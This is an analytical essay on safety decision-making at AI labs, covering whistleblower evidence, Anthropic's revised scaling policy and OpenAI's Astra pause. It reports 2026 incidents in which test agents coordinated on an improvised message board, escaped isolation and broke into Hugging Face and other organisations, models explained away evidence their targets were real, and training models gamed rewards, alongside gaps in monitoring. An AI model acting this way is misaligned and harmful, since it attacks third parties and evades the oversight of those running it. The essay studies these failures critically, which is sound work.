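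In a 2016 memo, the Facebook executive Andrew Bosworth appealed to the mission more bluntly than anyone in the accounts of AI labs. He wrote that connecting people might lead to deaths, through bullying or a terrorist attack, and that the company would keep doing it because connection was good in itself. Colleagues objected at the time. When BuzzFeed News published the memo in 2018, Bosworth said that he had never agreed with it and had written it to start an argument, and Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, rejected it. Readers can take the memo as evidence of recklessness or of open debate, depending on whether they believe Bosworth.

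Life inside Anthropic is much less well documented than life inside OpenAI. In *Anthropic Is at War With Itself*, Wong (2026) describes a company that keeps warning about AI but "can't quite bring itself to slow down". Zarkesh, Coxon and Benton have described the same conflict from the inside. There is no book about Anthropic comparable to Hao's on OpenAI, so the larger number of damaging scenes from OpenAI doesn't show that Anthropic behaves better.

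### Who is speaking, and why

People who leave a company differ from those who stay. One reader of French-Owen's essay remarked that most such essays blame the employer for what was a poor fit. French-Owen is a useful exception because he left on good terms and still described the pressure and secrecy. But he spent only about a year at OpenAI, working on a product, and would probably not have seen a dispute over a safety test. The company grew from 1,000 to 3,000 people in that time, which put him in "the top 30% by tenure", quoted in *Reflections on OpenAI* by Willison (2025). Few of the remaining staff could have compared the company with what it had been a year earlier.

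Hindsight is a particular problem with Adler's account of the split with Anthropic. Most of the dispute took place before he arrived, and he warns that he heard about it secondhand. He has also taken sides since. In January 2025 he publicly called the race to AGI a "very risky gamble" (Nolan 2025, *Another OpenAI researcher quits*), and he later joined 11 other former employees in a court brief opposing OpenAI's plan to end its nonprofit's control. But he also makes two points that a witness with a grudge would probably have left out. He defends former colleagues against the charge that they exaggerate their models' abilities to win publicity, and he thinks at least some of OpenAI's leaders would like to be more careful than competition allows.

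Notes written at the time rely less on memory than memoirs do, but they can be just as biased. Amodei now runs OpenAI's closest competitor, and Sutskever was arguing for Altman's removal. Some of the directors who received Sutskever's memos felt they confirmed what the directors already believed, so the memos may have influenced the board less than their content suggests.

Money can influence both praise and criticism. Someone replied to Voss's message that the value of an employee's stake in OpenAI was also at risk that week. The same was true for the hundreds of colleagues who threatened to resign. Many of them may have signed because they were loyal to Altman, worried about their shares or unwilling to be the one who didn't, and a reader can't tell which from a signature.

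Restrictive exit agreements have also kept some people quiet. In June 2024, 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published a letter saying that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that they gave few details. The agreements might have silenced them, or they might have had little to report. Silence from current staff is just as hard to interpret. Adler points out that the labs now restrict information so tightly that a person who raises no objection may not know what is going on.

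Journalists also choose whom to interview and what to include. Hao spoke to about 90 current and former OpenAI employees, which is a lot for a book. But if only 5% of a company of 3,000 thought it reckless, that would be 150 people, more than enough to supply several books with honest and consistent complaints. Readers therefore can't infer much about how common a view is from the number of critics a reporter finds. Hao also argues that AI companies resemble empires, and this thesis may have affected which scenes she kept. Sun interviewed friends and acquaintances as well as strangers. The promise of anonymity probably made them franker, but it also means nobody else can check what they told her.

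Several reports may also rest on one witness. Thubron's *Former OpenAI staffer reveals culture of secrecy, speed, and X obsession*, Willison and Entrepreneur all rely on French-Owen's essay, so together they add no evidence beyond it. Even allowing for such overlaps, the evidence supports some of the main claims about OpenAI much better than others.

| Claim about OpenAI | Who supports it | How strong the support is |
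|---|---|---|
| Products came to dominate research | Adler, French-Owen, Hao's interviewees, former staff quoted in The Irish Times | Strong, because people with different jobs and attitudes agree |
| Safety work can lose out to launches | Adler, the former safety lead Jan Leike, the two employees who warned executives by email | Strong, and the emails were written before the accident |
| Staff can speak openly about catastrophic risk | Voss, the current researcher | Mixed, since a former employee and Adler describe limits |
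| Working on such risks costs a person status | The current researcher, and Sun for Silicon Valley in general | Moderate |
| Altman withheld important information | Sutskever, Amodei, members of the board | Several witnesses, but they influenced one another and some are now rivals |
| Brockman answered a plan to avoid a race by asking how to win | Hedley | One person's memory of events nine years earlier |

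A complaint by Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, also fits the second claim. In 2025 he objected to a company statement about its approach to safety. According to Fortune (2025), he thought that under this approach concerns would count as alarmist without "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers", and staff would otherwise "just keep shipping". Thiokol's engineers faced the same burden of proof. But Brundage was interpreting a published text, so his time at OpenAI adds little to the argument.

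The older cases suggest that specific factual claims are easier to confirm than descriptions of people's attitudes. Shultz and Cheung made specific claims about blood tests, and Cheung wrote to federal regulators. Their inspectors found in early 2016 that the laboratory put patients in immediate jeopardy, and Theranos later voided two years of results from its own machines. Wynn-Williams writes that in 2014, as hatred of Muslims spread on Facebook in Myanmar, the company depended on a single Burmese-speaking contractor in Dublin to review posts. Reuters had reported in 2018 that only two reviewers spoke Burmese in early 2015, and Facebook admitted that year that it hadn't done enough to stop people from using the platform to incite violence. Her portraits of executives as indifferent are much harder to confirm.

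By that standard, Adler's claim that OpenAI lowered safeguards in response to rivals deserves more attention than anyone's opinion of Altman's character, because investigators could compare the dates of the companies' policy changes. The record of successful whistle-blowers is a biased guide, though, because Shultz and Cheung are famous for having been right, and nobody would have written a book about an employee who raised a false alarm at another start-up.

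## What the labs' own decisions show

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published unusually detailed, dated accounts of several safety decisions. The companies wrote most of these accounts themselves, so the accounts are better evidence of what happened than of why. They usually show whether a company changed its estimate of a risk, its threshold for accepting that risk, or its search for evidence.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

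Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed the company to stronger safeguards once its models reached certain levels of ability, such as the ability to help make biological weapons. Anthropic also promised to pause development and deployment if the safeguards weren't ready. Version 3.0, published on February 24, 2026, dropped the promise to pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, called this the biggest change, according to two researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Anthropic's announcement of the new version doesn't mention that the promise was dropped.

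Anthropic explained that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies also gave ambiguous results, and by the time they ended, more powerful models were available. Anthropic also said that governments had acted slowly, and that no company could meet the strictest security standards alone.

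Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, but turned its commitment to protect future models against state-backed hackers into a recommendation for the whole industry. Its old policy started from a high standard that it could lower if rivals didn't keep up, while the new one starts from a lower standard that it will raise if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. In return, Anthropic promised regular Risk Reports and a public list of nonbinding safety goals.

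The old promise was weaker than it looked. A footnote let Anthropic loosen its safeguards in an extreme emergency, and a later version extended this to any case where a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protection. The GovAI researchers had already thought the company was unlikely to pause. They also say Anthropic gave the impression that the commitment was binding and didn't correct people who believed this.

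Anthropic raised the threshold as its models were approaching it. The old policy had a threshold for a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6, it already had trouble ruling out that the model had reached this threshold. Version 3.0 of the policy has only a higher threshold, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. It also drops the company's promise to explain in writing, at the lower threshold, how it had reduced the risk to an acceptable level. The timing looks suspicious, but people tend to discover a threshold's flaws only when they have to apply it.

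Moving the threshold openly may have made Anthropic's estimates more honest. The GovAI researchers explain that the old policy gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could force it to pause. That reason is now weaker. But a pause would have shown governments and rivals that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and calling the risk unacceptable in a Risk Report while carrying on won't have the same effect. The researchers disliked the new policy at first but came to see it more favorably, in particular because they think the Risk Reports and public goals make the company more transparent. On balance, they also prefer a company to be honest about its constraints than to make promises it won't keep.

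If commitment to the mission protected safety, Anthropic should have kept to its limits when rivals didn't. The other two accounts both predict the change it made. In the policy, Anthropic warns that by falling behind it would lose its "ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit", reasoning that Zarkesh calls competitive altruism. In a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost, the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. A company that cared only about revenue could have made the same change and given the same reasons.

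The GovAI researchers pointed out that if the real problem is, as Anthropic argued, that no company can slow down alone, Anthropic should be pressing hard for regulation. In early 2026 they thought it was doing too little. By November, Amodei was calling for laws that would block the training of models whose safety hadn't kept up with their abilities. This is some evidence that Anthropic's argument was sincere, although a company that wanted to slow down without losing customers would also want its rivals to face the same rules.

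### Missed warnings at OpenAI

In July 2026, models taking a cybersecurity test inside OpenAI broke into Hugging Face. They worked as agents, carrying out long tasks on their own, and were supposed to be isolated from each other and the internet. The OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report (2026) shows that staff had several chances to realize that this isolation had failed.

| Date | What people or monitoring tools noticed | What OpenAI did |
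|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handle the July outage don't know how significant this is |
| June 27 | A tool detects scanning of the internal network, and responders trace it to agents in a cybersecurity test | On-call staff advise that there is no need to stop the test |
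| July 4–5 | A shared software store fails, and responders find that an intruder has had administrator-level control of it | Staff take it offline, repair it and restart cybersecurity tests on July 7 |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announces a break-in | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its own data is affected |
| July 19–20 | An alert leads investigators to the agents | OpenAI stops the tests, tells Hugging Face and goes public on July 21 |

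By July 8 the agents were back on the internet, and between July 11 and 13 they broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI found out a week later (Forlini, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 2026).

This was mainly a failure to look for evidence. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company already used automated monitors to read its models' written reasoning during many training runs and most internal coding work, but not during these tests. It had prioritized training and internal use because it considered them the most dangerous. OpenAI says its present system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

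Staff also seem to have treated the July outage as an ordinary security problem. They sensibly blocked the route the agents had used and told the software's maker about the flaw. But fixing it did not make the models less ready to exploit flaws, and within days the agents had found other flaws. NASA similarly blamed O-ring damage on a faulty leak check, changed the check and kept flying.

OpenAI brought in outside investigators to examine the agents' behavior, not these decisions. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI by two staff members from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The investigation mostly covered July 7 to 13 and excluded the earlier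 incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes. OpenAI did not pay the investigators, but it could remove non-public information from what they published.

The account of the missed warnings comes almost entirely from OpenAI. It is believable because it embarrasses the company, but it doesn't explain why the on-call staff let the test continue on June 27. They may have been protecting the schedule, as executives apparently were when two employees emailed them about weak monitoring. They may equally have seen dozens of similar alerts that turned out to be harmless. There is no evidence in the record that belief in OpenAI's mission influenced them. Pressure to finish the tests would fit the explanation based on incentives, but even without that pressure, scattered information would explain much of what happened. The team that saw the message board in May and the leaders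 who dealt with the outage in July knew different things, as the engineers and managers did before the *Challenger* launch.

OpenAI has since shifted the burden of proof. When one of the most serious alerts comes in, responders now have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm, and if they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity. In a hypothetical set of 200 such alerts, 10 are real, and staff can settle half of each kind within 30 minutes. If tests continue until someone proves there is danger, 5 real incidents carry on. Pausing tests until someone proves they are safe stops those 5 but also interrupts 95 harmless runs, or 19 for every real incident stopped. The interruptions may well be worthwhile, but a team that is late with a launch will notice them every week and won't see the accidents they prevent.

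### Anthropic corrects its own account

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. According to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic began on July 23, stopped all cybersecurity tests that day and had found three break-ins by the next day. The earliest dated from April, so Anthropic had held the evidence for up to three months before looking for it. An outside partner had accidentally left the test environments connected to the internet, and Claude models had attacked real organizations while looking for a practice target.

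On July 30 the company called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning that the fault lay mostly in the test setup. It said the models had been told they had no internet access and so believed, "arguably reasonably", that their targets were simulated. It also listed several differences from OpenAI's case, most of them in its own favor. For instance, its models had used an open connection instead of breaking out, and the newest had stopped when it realized its target was real.

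Much of this did not hold up under closer review. In September Anthropic concluded that the models had tended to explain away strong evidence that they were on the real internet. It reran the worst case, in which Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded malicious software to a public repository, and this time included clearer signs that the environment was real. The model mostly kept attacking and stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. The newest model may have stopped by luck, because it continued in most reruns. While collecting records for METR to review, Anthropic also found a fourth break-in, from January, that it had missed. It then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

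Anthropic admitted that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. It blamed its wish to disclose the incidents quickly, which is a fair excuse, since a more accurate report would have left the public uninformed for longer. Still, its first estimate was wrong in the direction that made both its models and the company look better than OpenAI. Someone who thinks commitment distorts judgment would expect that error, but would be less likely to expect the company to correct itself within weeks and publish the most damaging transcript. METR's involvement makes the correction harder to interpret, because a company that expects outsiders to read its records has a good reason to find its mistakes first.

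Anthropic's pre-release audits had given no warning of misbehavior as serious as these incidents. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company wrote that a large security campaign in the spring had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. OpenAI had left the same gap. If commitment were the main influence on how hard a lab looks for danger, Anthropic should have done noticeably better. The shared gap suggests a common cause, such as the cost of monitoring or a field-wide habit of treating tests as practice.

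The same post describes a less dramatic failure. Anthropic trains models in thousands of artificial environments, some of which accidentally reward cheating. Automated monitors flagged suspicious ones, but human reviewers dismissed some of these warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. This resembles the evaluator who accepts good news at once and questions bad news. But the company was also creating environments faster than it could check them, and overworked reviewers might have dismissed the same warnings even with no stake in the answer.

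### OpenAI slows Astra

On August 6, 2026, OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out a Critical level of cybersecurity ability in Astra, a model still in development. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company paused work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. Separately, after the Hugging Face incident, it had paused one form of training for two weeks in models meant for release. It held back its largest planned run until August 28.

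OpenAI raised its estimate of the danger and searched harder for evidence. Its written threshold also seems to have worked as intended. OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, when nobody had a model like Astra to sell, and the framework required the company to slow development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

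The expense and delay from this restraint are hard to estimate. OpenAI mentions "great cost and delays" but gives no figure. Experts told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI probably spent between $4 million and $15 million on computing to investigate the Hugging Face attack, not including the value of lost time. Astra came out 27 days after the first warning. Since OpenAI hadn't announced a release date, outsiders can't tell how many of those days the company would have needed anyway.

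Commitment alone can't easily explain why OpenAI acted first. A few days before OpenAI described its training pause, Anthropic said in a 186-page report that it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the report's safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called this "a bit of a script flip", because Anthropic had usually been the more cautious of the two in public. Anthropic later disclosed that it had also paused some training after its July incidents, so the contrast was smaller than it seemed.

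OpenAI had good business reasons to be careful. It had just had an embarrassing accident, it was preparing to sell shares to the public, and the federal government was reviewing new models. A second accident might have hurt the company more than a month's delay. Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, told Axios he thought OpenAI was making a legitimate effort. He also thought more of its researchers would have left without a pause, which gave the company another reason to be careful. Several senior safety staff had recently left. If Freedman is right, employees' beliefs protected safety by changing the company's incentives, so it is unclear whether beliefs or incentives mattered more.

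OpenAI also decided for itself when Astra was safe enough. Part of its evidence came from a test based on the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI reported that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56% of trials without its usual safeguards, and that Astra never did. That is encouraging, but a model may behave better when it recognizes a test. In August the company also announced that it would revise the Preparedness Framework, saying that most of it dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical. Anthropic had also rewritten its policy when its models approached the thresholds. The new version will show whether OpenAI wants a rule that fits present dangers better or one that is easier to satisfy.

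### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic slowed its own work several times in 2026.

| When | What Anthropic did | Why |
|---|---|---|
| February | Discarded three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview | The model was learning to game its rewards |
| April | Froze changes to its training environments for about a month | Faulty environments were getting past its checks, and over 10% turned out to have problems |
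| April to early summer | Moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new features | The risk of attack was growing faster than its defenses |
| After the July incidents | Paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks | It needed time to build better monitoring |
| November to January | Delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks | It wanted better security and alignment before starting |

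Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported the transfer of engineers together with the pauses that followed the incidents, but Anthropic dates most of this work to the spring. The timing matters because moving staff before an accident shows more foresight than moving them afterwards.

Anthropic described the first four steps together on August 31. It hadn't been using them to win praise at the time, which counts in favor of its sincerity. But the steps didn't require it to choose between safety and success. Even a lab that cared only about winning might have taken most of them, because models that cheat in training are worse products, and better security protects the company's secrets as well as the public.

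Anthropic's delay in training its next model is a harder test. Amodei announced it on November 30 and said that no incident had caused it, and that six weeks is "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). If Anthropic's lead were three months, the delay would use up half of it. The company also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more powerful models to safety projects (Rojas, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, 2026). Nine months earlier, it had dropped its general promise to pause.

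Anthropic tightened its own standard, without a disaster forcing it to, in a way that should help its rivals. This is the best evidence in the record that commitment can protect safety. One such decision is consistent with Zarkesh's account, since he says only that the bar for them is high, but many more would be hard to reconcile with it.

Competition is still part of the explanation. Anthropic first sold shares to the public on November 19, raising $81 billion, Ortutay reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). When it announced the delay 11 days later, it no longer had to worry about putting off buyers in the offering, and it had plenty of money to wait. Amodei had also been asking the industry to slow down since September, and would have looked insincere if Anthropic had raced ahead. Altman and others had backed that call, which may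 have made waiting seem less risky.

The summer's pauses may have had a similar cause. In late July, leaders and staff from several labs signed a letter asking the US government to help create a way to slow AI development if necessary. Fortune (2026) reported that some people in the industry saw the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic as a direct result of the letter. If companies will wait only when they expect others to, that supports the incentives account, and a public agreement could make restraint much easier. But both pauses followed accidents as well as the letter, so we can't tell from their timing which mattered more. Roon, a popular commentator on AI, welcomed the pauses and called for the labs to act proactively next time.

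Outsiders also can't check whether the delay would have happened without the safety concerns. Large training runs often need more preparation than planned, and a company could describe an ordinary delay as a cautious one. There is no evidence that Anthropic did this, and the transfer of staff makes it less likely, because the company loses their other work as well as time. The delay will be stronger evidence of caution if Anthropic starts in January only after showing what standard it set and how it met it.

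### Rating the written policies

Most companies haven't published enough about their decisions for this kind of comparison, so researchers often judge their written policies instead. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues rated the frontier safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, supporting each score with quotations from the framework. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, and Cohere, which sells AI models to businesses, scored lowest at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that combined the best practice of every competitor would have scored 54%, so an impossible standard doesn't fully explain the low scores.

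Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or lower on risk culture, which was one part of the governance rating. The median governance score was 20%, although a company that copied the best governance practice from each of its competitors would have scored 75%. Only Anthropic described a senior risk officer in any detail, and seven companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. Most companies also scored close to zero on promising to look for dangers that nobody had yet identified. That weakness looks more important after a summer in which agents built a message board that OpenAI's staff had not planned for.

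These scores are weak evidence about how people behave. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that written commitments may not match practice, and they measured whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. They didn't ask employees whether it was safe to report a problem. A company could therefore score well by promising to listen to staff it ignores, or badly because nobody wrote down that people there speak up freely. Since California can now fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, a cautious lawyer might also remove promises that the company intends to keep.

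Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy changed what the company promised about future models but left its existing safeguards in place, so a rating of the text could have moved sharply without any change in how staff worked. Anthropic had the highest score of the twelve in December 2025, a month before a Claude model first broke into a real company's systems without anyone there noticing.

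## Review inside the company: dissent, forecasts and separate risk staff

A written policy can require a review, but the quality of that review depends largely on who carries it out, what they have to put in writing and what happens to them if they object. Companies in other industries have tried appointing critics, asking teams to imagine failure, scoring forecasts and having risk staff report directly to the board. These methods are fairly cheap, and the reviewers can see confidential material, but the reviewers work for the company they are reviewing.

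### Appointed critics and real dissenters

A devil's advocate is someone a group appoints to argue against its preferred plan, whatever that person privately thinks. The role is meant to keep the group from accepting good news too quickly, and it lets people criticize a plan without seeming disloyal. Anthropic does something similar when it asks colleagues to look for weaknesses in a draft Risk Report.

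The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubted that role-playing could replace real disagreement. In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (2001), Nemeth, Brown and Rogers compared groups that faced a sincere dissenter with groups that faced one of three kinds of devil's advocate, which differed in what the group knew about the advocate's own opinion. Groups with a sincere dissenter came up with more and better solutions than any of the others. In a related experiment that year, people who heard a devil's advocate mostly thought of more reasons for their original view. They may have felt that they had considered the other side.

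Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) found a similar difference in how groups search for evidence. They gave groups of German managers and other employees a business decision to make and let each group choose what else to read. Groups usually picked articles that supported the option they already preferred. Real disagreement among the members reduced this bias more than an appointed critic did.

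These were short exercises, and having more ideas doesn't necessarily lead to a better decision. An appointed critic also seems better than none. Schwenk's 1990 review of earlier experiments found that groups made better decisions with a devil's advocate than with unchallenged expert advice. Debaters start to believe the side they are assigned, so an appointed critic may come to partly believe the criticism.

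Real dissenters can lose their influence if colleagues treat objecting as their role. James Thomson, who worked on Asia policy in the Johnson administration, described in 1968 how this happened to George Ball, a senior official who opposed escalating the Vietnam War. Colleagues warmly encouraged Ball to speak as the devil's advocate. He felt he had done his duty and they felt they had heard both sides, while the escalation continued. A lab that always invites the same worried researcher to the release meeting could end up discounting that researcher's objections in the same way.

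### When reluctant staff improve a decision

Dissent can also improve decisions even when nobody voices it. In *Optimal Dissent in Organizations* (2009), the economists Landier, Sraer and Thesmar model a firm in which one person chooses a project and another carries it out. People work harder on projects they like. If the two have different tastes, the person choosing can't count on the other's enthusiasm for a pet project and has more reason to follow the evidence.

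Suppose a lab's leader must choose between releasing a model now and rebuilding its safeguards first. Each option is equally likely to be the right choice, and the leader's evidence is correct 80% of the time. The leader values a successful release at 30 and a successful rebuild at 10. A right choice always succeeds if the staff like it but only 60% of the time if they don't, and a wrong choice always fails. The table shows what the leader expects to gain when the evidence favors rebuilding.

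| | Release now | Rebuild first | What the leader does |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Staff prefer to release** | 0.2 × 30 = 6 | 0.8 × 0.6 × 10 = 4.8 | Releases against the evidence |
| **Staff prefer to rebuild** | 0.2 × 0.6 × 30 = 3.6 | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | Rebuilds |

When the evidence favors release, the leader releases whichever staff they have. A leader with like-minded staff therefore always releases and succeeds 50% of the time. A leader with reluctant staff follows the evidence and succeeds 64% of the time, even though the staff work half-heartedly on releases. The full model includes another benefit. Staff who know that their leader responds to evidence work harder on a release, because they can infer from the order that the evidence was good.

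Dissent can do harm when the evidence is poor. If the leader's evidence were right only 60% of the time, the leader would release regardless of it, and reluctant staff would cut the success rate from 50% to 30%. Landier and colleagues find that dissent is most useful when information is valuable and the outlook is uncertain. The outlook is clearly uncertain when AI labs run safety tests, but it is less clear that the tests provide valuable information, since Anthropic has said that some of its tests couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold.

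Labs tend to hire people who share their assumptions, and so lose this benefit. Staff can also use their leverage for whatever they want. In 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave unless the board brought back the chief executive.

### Imagining that the project has failed

In a premortem, a team about to start a project imagines that the project has already failed badly. Each person spends a few minutes writing down why, and then everyone reads out their reasons. The psychologist Gary Klein, who popularized the method in 2007, meant it to counter overconfidence and the reluctance of worried people to speak up. Because the whole team has been told to explain a failure, people can raise their concerns as a helpful part of the exercise.

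In the 1989 study *Back to the Future*, Mitchell, Russo and Pennington asked people to explain events that were either certain or merely possible, and set in the past or the future. People gave more reasons, and more specific ones, when the event was certain, but whether it lay in the past or the future made little difference. The researchers counted the reasons but had no way to check whether they were correct. Klein overstated the result when he wrote that the study had found that imagining an event as past makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for it.

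Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) tested the premortem on students who were reviewing a university's plan for a flu epidemic. The premortem reduced their confidence in the plan more than other methods did, including listing what might go wrong. That is useful if the students had been overconfident, but the experiment couldn't show that they had been.

A premortem still seems worth doing because it takes an hour or less. If OpenAI's staff had held one in June 2026 and imagined that agents in a cybersecurity test had broken into another company, someone might have mentioned that nobody was monitoring those tests, or that an agent had already reached the internet in May. But two employees had already told executives about the weak monitoring, and the executives had put the schedule first. Someone still needs the authority to act on the worries a premortem raises.

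### Looking at the record of similar projects

Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, distinguish two ways to make a forecast. A person taking the inside view thinks about the plan at hand and its likely obstacles, while a person taking the outside view asks how similar projects turned out. Kahneman once worked on a team writing a school curriculum, which its members expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. He then asked the most experienced member how similar teams had done. The man said that perhaps 40% had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years, but he had not used this knowledge in his own estimate. The team carried on and finished eight years later.

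Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned the outside view into a procedure. A planner picks a group of similar past projects, finds how far their costs exceeded the forecasts and adjusts the new forecast accordingly. Flyvbjerg and colleagues found in 2002 that rail projects cost about 45% more than forecast, on average. British transport guidance from 2004 therefore recommended adding 40% to a rail budget for an even chance of staying within it, or 57% for an 80% chance. The adjustment counters both honest optimism and deliberate lowballing, which Flyvbjerg thinks is common when projects compete for funds.

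AI labs can draw on records of launch delays, faulty safeguards and agents that broke the rules, though they have no record of past catastrophes. How common an incident appears depends on the comparison chosen. Anthropic's four known break-ins look extremely rare against the 481 million records it searched, at about one per 120 million. But such incidents look almost routine when counted by company, since both OpenAI and Anthropic had at least one in the first seven months of 2026. A team that wants to go ahead can pick the more comforting comparison, so someone outside the team should choose it, preferably before the team knows what it will show.

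### Scoring a lab's own predictions

A lab can also record its predictions and score them later. Suppose that before each of 20 cybersecurity tests, staff estimate the chance that an agent will reach the internet without permission, and that this happens in four of them. The estimates can be graded with the Brier score, the same measure that determined the debaters' chances of a prize. It is the average squared error, so a lower score is better.

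| Forecaster | Forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| The test team | 5% every time | 0.183 |
| Someone relying on an earlier record of one incident in five tests | 20% every time | 0.160 |
| A skeptical colleague | 50% for six tests, three of which had incidents, and 5% for the other 14, one of which did | 0.122 |

If the team's 5% had been right, the chance of four or more incidents would have been less than 2%. The lab would have good reason to trust the team's next estimate less and the skeptic's more, without having to accuse the team of wishful thinking.

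Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) found that people in a forecasting tournament funded by a US intelligence agency predicted world events more accurately after brief training in probability, and when they worked in teams. But those forecasters had nothing to gain from any particular answer. At a lab where a high estimate of risk could delay a launch, people might lower their estimates, even if that meant a poor accuracy score months later.

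Scoring can also go badly wrong if the lab doesn't look hard for incidents. If the lab found only one of the four, the team's 5% forecast would seem exactly right. The team's score would improve to 0.048, and the skeptic's would worsen to about 0.077, even if the one incident came from the six tests the skeptic had worried about. The lab would then learn to ignore the skeptic, its best forecaster. This could easily happen, since Anthropic held evidence of a break-in for months before it searched for one. So the people who search for incidents shouldn't be the ones whose forecasts are scored.

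Forecasting scores for frequent incidents are also little help in judging how well a team would predict a catastrophe. A team that predicts small failures well might be completely wrong about a kind of disaster it has never seen.

### Risk officers at banks

Banks have long given risk decisions to separate staff. A chief risk officer reviews the risks that traders and lenders take, and is supposed to correct the optimism of people who earn bonuses from new business. A bank can give the officer much or little authority.

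*Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2013) measured the strength of risk management at more than 70 large US banking groups. Its index covered whether a bank had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was a senior executive and among the five best-paid executives, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. It also covered how often the board's risk committee met and how experienced its members were. Banks that scored higher before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans during it, and their shares fell less on their worst days.

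Cautious banks may be more likely to appoint strong risk officers. In that case, the same officer might achieve little at a reckless bank. Ellul and Yerramilli also followed banks from 1995 to 2010 and found that a stronger risk function in one year was associated with lower risk in the next. This makes it less likely that low risk came first and the strong officer later. But a board that has become nervous might hire an officer and cut risky lending in the same year, and the lower risk would then look like the officer's doing.

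The reporting line seems to matter as well. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) found that banks did better in the crisis if their risk officer reported to the board rather than the chief executive. The same doubt about cause and effect applies, but one plausible explanation is that an officer who reports to the chief executive has to bring unwelcome news to the person who is most committed to the plan and who decides the officer's future.

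The British bank HBOS shows how a system of separate risk staff can fail. Paul Moore, its head of regulatory risk, said that he warned the board the bank was growing too fast. The chief executive dismissed him in 2004. HBOS said this was part of a reorganization, and an inquiry it commissioned from its own auditor rejected Moore's complaints. The bank had to be rescued in 2008. International guidelines for banks now say that a chief risk officer should be dismissed only with the board's approval, and that the bank should disclose the dismissal and discuss the reasons with its regulator.

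Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has real authority but shares the final decision with the chief executive. When OpenAI's head of safety systems left in 2026, the company moved its safety teams under research, closer to the people who build its models. According to The Next Web, Mark Chen, the chief research officer, argued that this would involve the teams in decisions about a model from the start instead of only at a final check before launch. Critics replied that a safety team inside research has less power to delay a product.

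Safety staff who are involved early are more likely to catch problems while they are still easy to fix, but they may then find it hard to judge a model they helped to shape. A company could have some safety researchers work with the developers and others report separately. Turnover makes either arrangement harder to maintain. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) listed four departures from OpenAI's safety, ethics and alignment leadership by mid-August, during a reorganization of the teams that align its most powerful models.

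### Internal audit at a frontier lab

Internal auditors check whether the company's controls work as its leaders believe, and they report to the board. They don't decide whether a product is safe. Most large listed companies have internal auditors, but most of the AI companies' frameworks that Stelling and colleagues rated left them out.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, December 2025) describes an arrangement in which a Chief Audit Executive proposes an audit plan based on the company's largest risks and the board approves it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already calls for companies to make someone responsible for assuring the board that they manage severe risks properly, but it lets them choose how.

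| What auditors examine | A question they might ask | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Do the tests for dangerous abilities measure what staff think they measure? | Needs scarce experts, can delay releases and goes out of date fast |
| The systems around it | Does monitoring cover every place where agents run? | Touches sensitive infrastructure |
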